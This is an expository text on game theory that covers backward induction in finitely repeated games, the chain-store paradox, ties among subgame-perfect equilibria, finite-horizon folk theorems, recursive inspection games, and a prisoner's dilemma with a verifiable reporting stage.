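Player 1 should cooperate first against tit-for-tat but defect first against a player who always defects. No strategy is best against both, so the game has no dominant strategy. Against tit-for-tat, the advantage of cooperating until the last round over always defecting grows with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while defecting every time earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

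Finite repetition does not produce cooperation in equilibrium. If Player 1 cooperates and then defects, tit-for-tat gives Player 2 a total of 3 + 0 = 3, while cooperating and then defecting would give 3 + 1 = 4. But repetition changes what the players need to know. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player can defect without predicting what the other will do. With two rounds, Player 1 defects at the start because they predict that Player 2 will defect in the second round in any case. With three rounds, Player 1 must also expect Player 2 to predict that Player 1 will defect in the third round in any case, because otherwise Player 2 might cooperate in the second round to keep Player 1 cooperating in the third.

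### Nash equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to mutual defection in every round. We therefore don't need to require equilibrium in every subgame, as we have so far, to rule out cooperation in this game.

Osborne's proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a Nash equilibrium in which somebody cooperates in at least one round, and look at the last such round. A player who cooperates there could instead defect from that round until the end. This gains at least 1 in that round. In each later round, the original plan gave the player 1, because both players were defecting, and the new plan gives at least 1, because a player who defects never gets less than 1. The player gains overall, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

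A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The argument works because this payoff equals the stage game's equilibrium payoff in the prisoner's dilemma: a player can always guarantee 1 by defecting. Once the players are due to defect for the rest of the game, they therefore cannot threaten each other with anything worse.

Nash equilibria can still differ in what the players would do at histories that never occur. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that if one player always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, but may plan to cooperate permanently if the first player cooperates ten times. With our payoffs, whether this pair of strategies is an equilibrium depends on the length of the game. By cooperating for ten rounds and then defecting, the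 first player would lose 1 in each of those ten rounds and gain 4 in every later round. With twelve rounds the first player would lose 10 and gain 8, so the pair is an equilibrium. With thirteen rounds the gain would be 12, so the first player would rather switch.

Rasmusen also uses the result to show that binding promises may not be enough. If both players had to commit to a strategy for the whole game at the same time, they would choose a Nash equilibrium and so still defect throughout. Commitment helps if one player goes first. If Player 1 publicly commits to the grim strategy for ten rounds, Player 2 does best to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 27 and Player 2 a payoff of 32. Without the commitment, each would get 10.

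Most stage games leave more room for threats than the prisoner's dilemma does. In an example from Osborne's lecture, each player chooses A, B or C. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs.

| Own action | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium of the stage game is for both players to choose B, which gives each of them 2. But a player who chooses C limits the other to at most 1. Suppose the game lasts four rounds and both players plan to choose A twice and then B twice, switching to C for the rest of the game if anyone deviates from A in the first two rounds. Following the plan earns 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. Deviating in the first round earns at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, and deviating in the second earns at most 3 + 4 +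 1 + 1 = 9. In the last two rounds neither player gains by deviating, because B is the best reply to B. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although A is not an equilibrium action in the stage game.

It is not subgame perfect, because neither player would carry out the punishment. Choosing C always gives a player a payoff of 0, while choosing B gives at least 1. Since the stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, the theorem applies, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium both players choose B in all four rounds.

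### The chain-store game

Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) describes the best-known game in which Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection differ over many rounds. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor, who has a single chance to open a shop. The competitors decide one after another. If one enters, the chain store responds either cooperatively or aggressively, and everyone learns what happened before the next competitor decides. Rosenthal lists the payoffs for each town.

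| What happens in the town | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters, the chain store cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters, the chain store is aggressive | 0 | 0 |

Both sides rank the outcomes as they do in the entry game. The chain store's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all 20 towns, so it might seem worthwhile to fight early entrants to deter the rest.

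Backward induction starts in the last town. If the twentieth competitor enters, the chain store gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from fighting, and it has no later competitors to deter. It would therefore cooperate, so the competitor enters, whatever happened in the other 19 towns. In town 19, fighting would lower the chain store's payoff by 2 and could not keep the twentieth competitor out. The chain store cooperates there too, and the same reasoning applies to every town back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the chain store always cooperates. It earns 20 × 2 = 40, compared with 100 if every competitor had stayed out.

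The game has many other Nash equilibria. In one of them, the chain store plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters. Each competitor gets 1 and would get 0 by entering, and the chain store gets its highest possible payoff. More generally, for any set of towns there is an equilibrium in which only the competitors in those towns enter, and the chain store plans to cooperate there and fight everywhere else. There are 2²⁰ such sets, more than a million, and each gives a different course of play. The chain store never actually fights in any of these equilibria, because a competitor who expected a fight would stay out.

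The prisoner's dilemma has no equilibria of this kind because its players already get their minmax payoffs when both defect. A competitor in the chain-store game gets 2 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but a threat to fight can hold the competitor down to 1. As in the single entry game, the chain store loses nothing by making the threat as long as it works.

Most people would accept that the threat is empty with a single town, but this is harder to believe with 20 towns. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines that the first seven competitors enter and the chain store fights them all. The eighth competitor now has to decide whether to trust the backward induction argument or the chain store's record of fighting. If the next nine competitors stay out, the chain store will have earned 45, already more than the 40 it would get from cooperating in all 20 towns. Even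 if it took twelve fights to deter the remaining eight competitors, the chain store would still earn 40.

Selten accepted the induction as correct but thought that well-informed people would not follow it, and he called this conflict between the theory and plausible behaviour a paradox. He believed one could explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by supposing that players come to care about more than the stated payoffs as the game goes on. He found this explanation less satisfactory for the chain store game and argued for a theory of limited rationality, in which people can understand the rational solution of a problem and still not act on it. Others have kept the players rational and assumed that the competitors have some doubt about the chain store.

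Trockel tried to make deterrence rational without any such doubt by changing the order of moves. In his version, the chain store secretly decides how it would respond to entry in each town before the competitor there makes its choice. He argues that this is an equally good model of Selten's story, since the decision takes effect only if the competitor enters. But the competitor's choice no longer starts a subgame, and "stay out" with "fight" becomes a sequential equilibrium of the game in one town. With two equilibria in each town, the chain store's early behaviour can determine which one later competitors expect, and a reputation for fighting can be profitable.

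Trockel's solution depends on the chain store being certain that a competitor will stay out. Selten's perfect equilibrium allows for a small chance that the twentieth competitor enters by mistake. The chain store therefore plans to cooperate in the last town, and the induction runs back to the first town as before. Trockel prefers sequential equilibrium because he thinks it already captures everything that rationality requires.

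## When the prediction is unique

In the chain-store game, backward induction selects one equilibrium from more than a million. In other games it leaves two, or infinitely many. With perfect information, more than one can remain only if some player is indifferent between two outcomes. With simultaneous moves, several can also remain because a single round has several equilibria, and players can then choose among them based on earlier moves.

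### Relevant ties

A relevant tie occurs when a player's choice can decide between two outcomes that give that player the same payoff. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game got 1 when the entrant stays out, the same as it gets from accommodating. This tie is not relevant, because the entrant decides between those two outcomes. The incumbent chooses only between accommodating, which gives it 1, and fighting, which gives it −1.

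Apt and Simon prove that a finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. At a last decision, the mover's payoffs all differ, so only one action is best. At an earlier decision, the game that follows each action has only one equilibrium, so each action leads to a single outcome. These outcomes give the mover different payoffs, so only one action is best. The same reasoning applies at every decision back to the first move.

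The ultimatum game shows what a relevant tie can do. Player 1 proposes how to divide 100 units, in whole units, and Player 2 accepts or rejects. If Player 2 rejects, both get nothing. Player 2 does better to accept any offer of 1 or more, but gets 0 either way from an offer of 0. The analyst can therefore note either action there:

- If Player 2 would accept 0, Player 1 offers 0 and keeps 100.
- If Player 2 would reject 0, Player 1 offers 1 and keeps 99.

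Both are subgame-perfect equilibria. Player 2 could also randomise, accepting an offer of 0 with probability p. Player 1 would then expect 100p from offering 0 and get 99 for certain from offering 1, so offering 0 is optimal only if p is at least 0.99. No subgame-perfect equilibrium has an offer above 1. Nash equilibrium allows higher offers, since Player 2 can plan to reject anything below, say, 60, and Player 1 then does best to offer 60. Each of the 101 possible divisions results from some Nash equilibrium.

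Here the tie changes Player 1's payoff by only one unit. If there were two units to divide instead of 100, Player 1 would get either everything or half, depending on how the tie is broken.

A relevant tie does not always produce a second solution. Suppose the entrant gets 0 instead of −1 when the incumbent fights. This creates a relevant tie, because the entrant's choice can decide between staying out and a price war, and both now give it 0. But the incumbent would accommodate, so the entrant compares 0 from staying out with 1 from entering, and the prediction does not change. A tie can produce a second solution only if it arises in a comparison the analyst makes during backward induction.

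### Ties that do not affect anyone else

When the second player in matching pennies can see the first coin, the first player loses whether they show heads or tails. There are two subgame-perfect equilibria, one for each choice, with the same payoffs. The ultimatum game is a problem because Player 2 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0, while Player 1 prefers acceptance.

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, studied games in which this cannot happen. Their condition has the forbidding name "transference of decisionmaker indifference": whenever two strategies give a player the same payoff, they give everybody else the same payoffs too. In symbols, for any two strategies r and t of player i and any strategies s₋ᵢ of the others,

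if uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ), then uⱼ(r, s₋ᵢ) = uⱼ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player j.

In some games, whenever a player has several equally good actions, those actions lead to the same payoffs for everyone. Games without relevant ties satisfy this condition, and so do games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Apt and Simon prove that all subgame-perfect equilibria of such a game have the same payoffs. The analyst can pick any of the tied actions without changing the rest of the calculation. In a chess position, for example, a player may have a dozen equally good moves, but every solution ends in the same result.

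Marx and Swinkels studied another way of solving games, which is to list the strategies in a table and repeatedly delete any strategy that another one weakly dominates. The accompanying table shows this for the four-move centipede game, with payoffs in dollars and Player 1's payoff listed first. It leaves out what players plan to do after they have ended the game by taking.

| | Player 2 takes at move 2 | Player 2 passes, then takes at move 4 | Player 2 always passes |
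|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes at move 1** | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 |
| **Player 1 passes, then takes at move 3** | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.60, 0.40 | 1.60, 0.40 |
| **Player 1 always passes** | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80, 3.20 | 6.40, 1.60 |

For Player 2, taking at move 4 weakly dominates always passing. It gives $3.20 instead of $1.60 if Player 1 always passes, and the same payoff otherwise. After we delete the last column, taking at move 3 weakly dominates always passing for Player 1, so we delete the last row too. Then, for Player 2, taking at move 2 weakly dominates waiting until move 4. Finally, Player 1 takes at move 1, which gives $0.40 instead of $0.20. Each deletion corresponds to one step of backward induction. But the deletions determine only the course of play, and subgame perfection also requires specifying what the players would do at moves 3 and 4.

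The order in which the analyst deletes strategies can matter. Suppose Player 1 proposes plan A or plan B, and Player 2 sees the proposal and agrees or refuses. If Player 2 agrees, Player 1 gets 1 from either plan, and Player 2 gets 1 from A and 2 from B. If Player 2 refuses, both get 0.

| | Agree to both | Agree only to A | Agree only to B | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
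| **Propose B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three different predictions, depending on the order in which the analyst deletes weakly dominated strategies. "Agree to both" weakly dominates Player 2's other three strategies. If the analyst deletes all three at once, Player 1 is indifferent between the plans and both survive, which matches the two solutions of backward induction. If the analyst starts by deleting only "agree only to B" and "refuse both", then "propose A" weakly dominates "propose B", because Player 2 might still refuse B. Deleting "propose B" leaves only plan A. Starting instead with "agree only to A" and "refuse both" leaves only plan B.

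To avoid this, Marx and Swinkels define "nice" weak dominance, which allows a deletion only if, whenever the player is indifferent between the deleted strategy and the one that dominates it, everyone else is too. Deleting Player 2's three strategies meets this condition, but deleting "propose B" does not, because Player 2 prefers B. Under this rule the order of deletion does not matter, and both plans survive. In games that satisfy the transference condition, ordinary weak dominance is always nice, so every order leads to the same result, except for the names of strategies and duplicates with identical payoffs.

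### Cautious choices among tied solutions

In the ultimatum game, Player 1 might reasonably offer 1 to be safe. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* turns this idea into three rules under which players choose the action whose worst possible result is best for them. The rules differ in which later actions count as possible.

The paper compares them in a game where players take turns to stop or pass. In the table, Player 1's payoff comes first.

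| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 2.5, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0, 3 |
| – | Nobody stops | 3, 3 |

Player 2 is indifferent at move 4. If Player 2 would pass there, both players pass throughout. If Player 2 would stop there, Player 1 stops at move 3 to avoid getting 0, so Player 2 stops at move 2. In both solutions, Player 1 passes at move 1 and gets 3.

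Under "actionwise caution", Player 1 treats a later action as possible if it belongs to any solution. Passing at moves 2 and 3 belongs to one solution and stopping at move 4 belongs to the other, so Player 1 must allow for a path that combines these actions and ends in a payoff of 0. Player 1 therefore stops at once and takes 2.5, although no backward induction solution begins that way. This caution is odd because the path Player 1 fears includes Player 1's own decision to pass at move 3, where the same rule would have Player 1 stop.

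"Recursive caution" also adds these cautious choices to the possibilities that earlier movers must consider. Suppose that before move 1, Player 2 can end the game for a payoff of 0.5. Under recursive caution, Player 2 ends it in case Player 1 stops at move 1 and leaves Player 2 with 0, whereas under actionwise caution, Player 2 lets the game begin.

Under "recursive-consistent caution", each player assumes that all later movers will follow the same rule. Player 1 would stop at move 3 and Player 2 would stop at move 2, so Player 1 can safely pass at move 1 and get 3. The paper proves that this rule always chooses from the backward induction solutions, so it is the only one of the three rules that settles ties without introducing new predictions.

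All three rules lead Player 1 to offer 1 in the ultimatum game. None of them helps choose between plans A and B, where the indifferent player moves first and gets 1 from either plan whatever happens.

### Several equilibria in one round

If a stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, the players play that equilibrium in every round. If there are several, they can agree to finish with a good one when everyone has behaved well and a bad one otherwise. Suppose two players play the following game twice and see the first result before the second round.

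| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The four cells with L and M are a prisoner's dilemma, in which M means cooperating and L means defecting. Both players choosing L is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 each. The third action, R, adds an equilibrium in which both choose R and get 3 each, and another in which both randomise between L and R and get an expected payoff of ¾ each. Both choosing M is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 4 by switching to L.

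Suppose both players plan to choose M in the first round. In the second round, they choose R if both chose M, and L otherwise. These second-round choices form an equilibrium after every history. Adding the second-round payoffs to those of the first round gives this table.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 6 | **7, 7** | 1, 1 |
| **R** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

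A player who switches from M to L gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second, ending up with 6 instead of 7. The plan is therefore subgame perfect, even though M is not an equilibrium action in a single round. It works because the second round has two pure-strategy equilibria, and neither player gains by deviating alone from the one they have agreed on. In the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate later was empty because the last round had only one equilibrium.

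But the players could also choose R twice in equilibrium, for a total of 6 each, or L twice, for a total of 2 each. They cannot tell from backward induction which equilibrium to expect.

The players may also not carry out the punishment. After a deviation, both get 1 by choosing L, but both would rather choose R and get 3. If they can talk between rounds, they may well agree to do that. Each then gets 3 in the second round whatever happened in the first, so deviating gives 5 + 3 = 8 and the punishment no longer deters it. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the game gets longer, the payoffs from equilibria that survive such talks either shrink towards a single point or come to lie along the frontier where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The objection would have less force in our example if the game had two further equilibria,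 one giving 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other the reverse. The players could then punish a deviator with the equilibrium that gives the deviator 1, and the other player would lose by agreeing to go back to R.

### Folk theorems for finite games

With more rounds, the players can choose M in every round but the last, and R in the last, switching to L for the rest of the game if anyone deviates. Their average payoff then approaches 4 per round as the game gets longer. Many other averages are possible. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, because the original version, for games that go on forever, was widely known before anyone published it.

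Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved one for subgame-perfect equilibria of games with a known last round. Take any payoffs that the players could get on average by some mixture of outcomes, and that give each player more than their minmax payoff, the least that the others can hold them to. If the game is long enough, it has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close to these as we like. The theorem has two conditions:

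- The set of possible average payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With two players, for example, it must fill an area and not just a line.
- Each player has at least two equilibria of the stage game with different payoffs.

Our game with L, M and R satisfies both conditions, so subgame perfection rules out very little when the game is long. If players can't randomize when punishing each other, the minmax payoff is 1, the most a player can get when the other chooses L. The players might therefore average almost 4 each, or barely more than 1 each. They might also alternate between both choosing M and one choosing L against the other's M, which gives the player who chooses L an average of 4.5 and the other 2.

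As Smith (1995) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, the players in the proof reserve a fixed number of rounds at the end. In these rounds they play good equilibria if no one has deviated, and the deviator's worst equilibrium if someone has. In our game, five closing rounds put 5 × 2 = 10 units at stake for each player. Earlier, the players can use the same punishments as in an infinite game, because plenty of rounds remain. The length of the closing phase does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds it hardly affects the average payoff.

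The dimension condition is there because the players must be able to punish one person without punishing another equally. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, discuss a three-player example in which Players 2 and 3 always get the same payoff. The stage game has equilibria worth 3, 2 and 1.5 to every player, and each player's minmax payoff is 0. But whatever the others are supposed to do in a round, either Player 2 or Player 3 can secure an expected payoff of at least 0.5, and the other then gets the same. So no subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them an average payoff below 0.5, however long the game lasts.

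Smith replaced the condition about two equilibrium payoffs with a weaker one, which he showed to be both necessary and sufficient. In his example, Player 3 gets either 2 or 3 in the equilibria of the stage game, while Players 1 and 2 get 2 in all of them. The end of the game can therefore be used to influence only Player 3. But that is enough to start a chain:

1. The players threaten Player 3 with the worse equilibrium at the end. This makes Player 3 willing to choose a bad action, R, for several rounds before that.
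2. While Player 3 is choosing R, the only equilibrium between Players 1 and 2 gives Player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2 can now get 1 or 2, so the others have something to threaten Player 2 with in still earlier rounds.
3. Players 2 and 3 together can then choose actions that leave Player 1 with at most 0 instead of 2, so Player 1 too has something to lose.

Without discounting, all subgame-perfect equilibria give Player 2 the same payoff if the game has fewer than five rounds, and give Player 1 the same payoff if it has fewer than 19.

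If no such chain reaches every player, the players it does not reach average their one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, no matter how long the game is. In the prisoner's dilemma the chain never starts, because both players have just one equilibrium payoff. Smith points out that his condition differs from Benoit and Krishna's only in special games, since if one player has several equilibrium payoffs, changing the game's payoffs slightly would normally give every player several.

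Smith's proof contained a mistake. *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"* (2018) gives a counterexample in which the strategies he constructed are not subgame perfect, and a new proof that his characterisation is right. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020) drops such conditions and describes, for any stage game, the payoffs that subgame-perfect equilibria approach as the number of rounds grows, provided that any randomising is observed.

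### When players can depart from the stage equilibria

A folk theorem is about which average payoffs are possible. Yang and Rinard asked a more basic question: for which stage games can a subgame-perfect equilibrium ever include a round that is not itself an equilibrium? For two players, they found the exact answer. It is possible, given enough rounds, in either of these cases:

- Both players have more than one equilibrium payoff in the stage game, and at least one combination of actions is not an equilibrium.
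- Only one player has more than one equilibrium payoff, and there is a combination, possibly randomised, in which that player could do better by switching but the other player could not.

In the second case, only one of the two players can be threatened, so the other must already be making a best response. The smallest example has these payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
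|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The column player gets 1 in every cell and never has a reason to deviate. The row player gets 3 in the equilibrium (Top, Left) and 1 in the equilibrium (Bottom, Right). In a game with two rounds, the players can start with (Bottom, Left) and then play (Top, Left) if the row player chose Bottom, or (Bottom, Right) otherwise. By switching to Top in the first round, the row player would gain 1 but lose 2 in the second. The gain and loss are the same as in the game with L, M and R, but here the threat benefits neither player. The row player gets 2 + 3 = 5 instead of the 6 from playing (Top, Left) twice, and the column player gets 2 either way.

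Checking short versions of a repeated game cannot show that every round must be an equilibrium of the stage game in longer versions. Yang and Rinard construct a family of games in which two bad outcomes each give Player 1 a payoff α < 2. A round that is not an equilibrium cannot occur if there are fewer than (2 − α)/2 rounds, but can occur if there are more than 3 − α. With α = −98, every round must be an equilibrium in games of up to 49 rounds, but not in a game of 102 rounds. Yang and Rinard therefore give an algorithm that uses only the stage game to decide whether a non-equilibrium round is possible for some number of rounds. With more than two players, the exact condition is still unknown.

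Randomising can also matter. With α = 1, players limited to pure strategies can never depart from the stage equilibria. If Player 1 may randomise, three rounds are enough for a departure. Player 1 then sometimes takes an action in the first round that lowers their payoff by 1, and the players make up for this loss by choosing better equilibria afterwards.

### One equilibrium without a dominant action

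The theorem about repeated games requires the stage game to have a single equilibrium but not a dominant action, so it also covers matching pennies. Inspection games likewise have a unique prediction without a dominant action, even though their stakes change from round to round.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other player, the inspectee, would like to break a rule, for instance by diverting nuclear material, and can see when inspections take place. If the inspector inspects during a violation, the game ends and the inspectee pays a penalty.

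In an inspection game with two periods, one inspection and one intended violation, the inspectee gets 1 for a successful violation and −1 for getting caught. The inspector's payoff is the negative of the inspectee's. We solve the second period first. If the inspection is still available, the inspector will use it and the inspectee will obey, so both get 0. If it has been used, the inspectee will violate and the inspector gets −1. The table shows the inspector's payoffs in the first period, using these results as the second-period payoffs.

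| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The inspector wants to inspect only if the inspectee violates, and the inspectee wants to violate only if the inspector waits, so neither has a dominant action. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the inspector's expected payoff is −p when the inspectee obeys and 2p − 1 when the inspectee violates. These are equal when p = ⅓. A similar calculation shows that the inspectee violates with probability ⅓. This is the only equilibrium, and the inspector's expected payoff is −⅓.

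With three periods, the analyst enters −⅓, the inspector's expected payoff in the two-period game, in the cell where the inspector waits and the inspectee obeys. In the resulting equilibrium, the inspector inspects and the inspectee violates in the first period with probability one quarter each, and the inspector's expected payoff is −½. Von Stengel's general formula covers n periods with one inspection and one violation. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/(n + 1) and has an expected payoff of −(n − 1)/(n + 1). Von Stengel proves that the equilibrium is unique at every stage, except when the inspectee has nothing left to gain from violating.

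This procedure seems to assume, unrealistically, that the inspector learns about violations that no inspection caught. This does not matter in our example because the inspectee has nothing more to do after a successful violation, so the inspector loses nothing by acting as if the violation were still to come. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's probabilities stay the same even with several violations of different value, so the inspector never needs the missing information.

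A unique mixed equilibrium is harder to rely on than a dominant action. The inspector's probability of one third makes the inspectee indifferent, and the inspectee's probability of violating makes the inspector indifferent. If the inspector expected the inspectee to violate half the time, inspecting for certain would be better.

The inspection game in this example is zero-sum, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs. Suppose Player 1 got 5 in one equilibrium and 3 in another. In the first, Player 2 cannot push Player 1 below 5 by switching strategies, since Player 2 would gain whatever Player 1 lost. Player 1's strategy in the first equilibrium therefore earns at least 5 against any strategy. Player 1 could switch to it in the second and get more than 3, so the second is not an equilibrium. An analyst can therefore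 replace any zero-sum subgame with a single pair of payoffs, and the players cannot use better or worse equilibria of that subgame to reward or threaten each other.

In almost all zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are unique as well. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, contrast this with a game in which two players each get 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. It has three equilibria: both choose the first action, both choose the second, or each chooses the first with probability one third. Small changes to the payoffs do not remove any of them.

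### When there is no equilibrium at all

Every finite game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, if players may randomise when they move simultaneously. A game with infinitely many actions may have none. For example, a player who can name any number below 1, and gets that number as a payoff, has no best choice. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that players can choose the endpoints of any range and that small changes in actions cause only small changes in payoffs. Even then, ties in payoffs can prevent an equilibrium from existing.

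Suppose the players in the ultimatum game can divide the 100 units as finely as they like. If Player 2 rejected an offer of 0, Player 1 would want to make the smallest possible positive offer, but no such offer exists. The same problem arises if Player 2 accepts 0 with any probability below 1, because Player 1 can always do better with a small enough positive offer. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, Player 2 therefore accepts 0 for certain. The second solution of the whole-unit version disappears, and the remaining equilibrium exists only because Player 2 breaks the tie in Player 1's favour.

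He and Sun (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information*, review when subgame-perfect equilibria exist. Christopher Harris showed in 1985 that, under the usual assumptions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomising exists if players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and face no chance moves. With chance moves, such an equilibrium may not exist, as Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson showed with a four-stage example in 1995. In 2003, Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti found a five-stage game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium even if players randomise.

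Simultaneous moves cause the same problem in shorter games. Harris, Reny and Robson describe a game with only two stages, and two players in each, that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. They showed that one exists if all players can observe a public random signal, such as a number drawn between 0 and 1, before each stage and let their choices depend on it. He and Sun prove that the signal is unnecessary if chance also moves in every period with more than one active player, and no single result of the chance move has positive probability. A firm's uncertain demand, drawn from a continuous range, would qualify, but a coin toss would not.

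## Adding a report after the moves

In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can defect without consequences because nothing comes afterwards. A reporting stage adds a step after the moves in which players can send a message about what someone did, and the message may change the payoffs. To use backward induction, we therefore first have to work out whether anyone would want to send it.

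Suppose the reports are verifiable, meaning that an outsider such as a court can check them. A false accusation then does not harm the accused. This assumption sets aside the harder problem of unverifiable reports.

### A prisoner's dilemma with reports

The following game is our own illustration, not one from the literature. Each round has two steps:

1. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects).
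2. Both see the moves, and each decides whether to report the other to a referee, again at the same time.

The referee checks every report. A defector pays a fine of 3 if the other player reports them, and a cooperator never pays. The game lasts ten rounds.

A player's fine depends only on what the other player reports. In the last round, a player deciding whether to report therefore has to consider only what the report itself costs or earns.

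Suppose a report costs the sender 1 and earns nothing. In the last round, silence is dominant because reporting leaves a player 1 worse off whatever the other does. Since nobody reports, no defector pays the fine, so the moves have their usual payoffs and both players defect. By backward induction, as in the game without reports, both defect in all ten rounds and earn a total of 10 each.

The threat of a report does create new Nash equilibria. In a single round, both players could plan to cooperate and to report the other for defecting. A player who switched to defecting would get 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 3, and neither has to report because nobody defects. Defecting no longer guarantees a payoff of at least 1, as it did without reports, because the other player can defect too and report them. But the threat is empty, like the incumbent's threat of a price war. Once the other player has defected,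 reporting them lowers the reporter's own payoff by 1 and recovers nothing, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

Now suppose the referee adds 1 to the reporter's payoff for a true report, which names a defector, and subtracts 1 for a false report, which names a cooperator. Reporting exactly the defectors is then dominant in the last round, and we can add the resulting payoffs to the table for the moves.

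| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

A lone defector gets 5 − 3 = 2, and the other player gets 0 plus the reward of 1. If both defect, each gets 1 from the moves, loses 3 and gains the reward of 1, for a total of −1. Cooperating is now better by 1 against a cooperator and by 2 against a defector, so both cooperate.

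By backward induction, a player can't get better treatment later by overlooking a defection, because both players will cooperate in every later round whether or not anyone reports now. Cooperation in all ten rounds is the only solution, and each player gets 30. If nobody makes a mistake, the referee never collects a fine or pays a reward. A reward of 0.01 would work just as well, because the fine deters defection and the reward only has to make reporting worthwhile.

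### Reports that cost and earn nothing

If reporting doesn't change a player's own payoff, the player is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, but the choice matters a great deal to the other player. This is a relevant tie like the one in the ultimatum game, and it has large effects here. The players' moves in the first step depend on who they expect to report defectors.

| Who reports defectors | What the players do | Payoffs |
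|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Both players | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Only Player 1 | Player 1 defects, Player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 |

All three are subgame perfect. In the last and oddest, only Player 2 faces a fine, so Player 2 cooperates and Player 1 defects. Player 2 would do much better if Player 1 expected a report, but Player 2 can send one only after Player 1 has defected, when a report recovers none of the loss. The players can also report a defection with some probability p. Cooperating is then a best reply to cooperating if the expected fine 3p is at least 2, so p must be at least 2/3.

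Selten's perfect equilibrium does not help choose between these outcomes, because a report does not affect its sender's payoff, whatever mistakes the other player makes. In a longer game, players can also use the different outcomes as rewards and punishments, as in the game with L, M and R.

The fine is 3 in all three versions, and only the sender's own payoff from reporting changes. A cost of one hundredth of a unit leads to defection in every round, and a reward of the same size leads to cooperation in every round. Anyone applying the model therefore has to know about small costs and rewards that are easy to leave out of a payoff table, such as the time it takes to file a complaint, a dislike of informers, or the satisfaction of seeing a cheat fined.

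### How large the fine must be

Let F be the fine and r the reward for a true report, and suppose that r is positive, so that players always report defectors. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 − F by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 − F + r by defecting and 0 + r by cooperating. The reward appears on both sides of this second comparison and cancels out. Cooperating is therefore dominant if

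F > max(5 − 3, 1 − 0) = 2.

In words, the fine must exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator and also the gain from defecting against a defector.

Defecting is still dominant if the fine F is below 1, but neither action is dominant if F is between 1 and 2. For example, if F is 1.5 and r is 1, a player gets 3.5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but 1 instead of 0.5 by cooperating with a defector. The round then has two equilibria in which exactly one player defects, and a third in which each player cooperates with probability one half.

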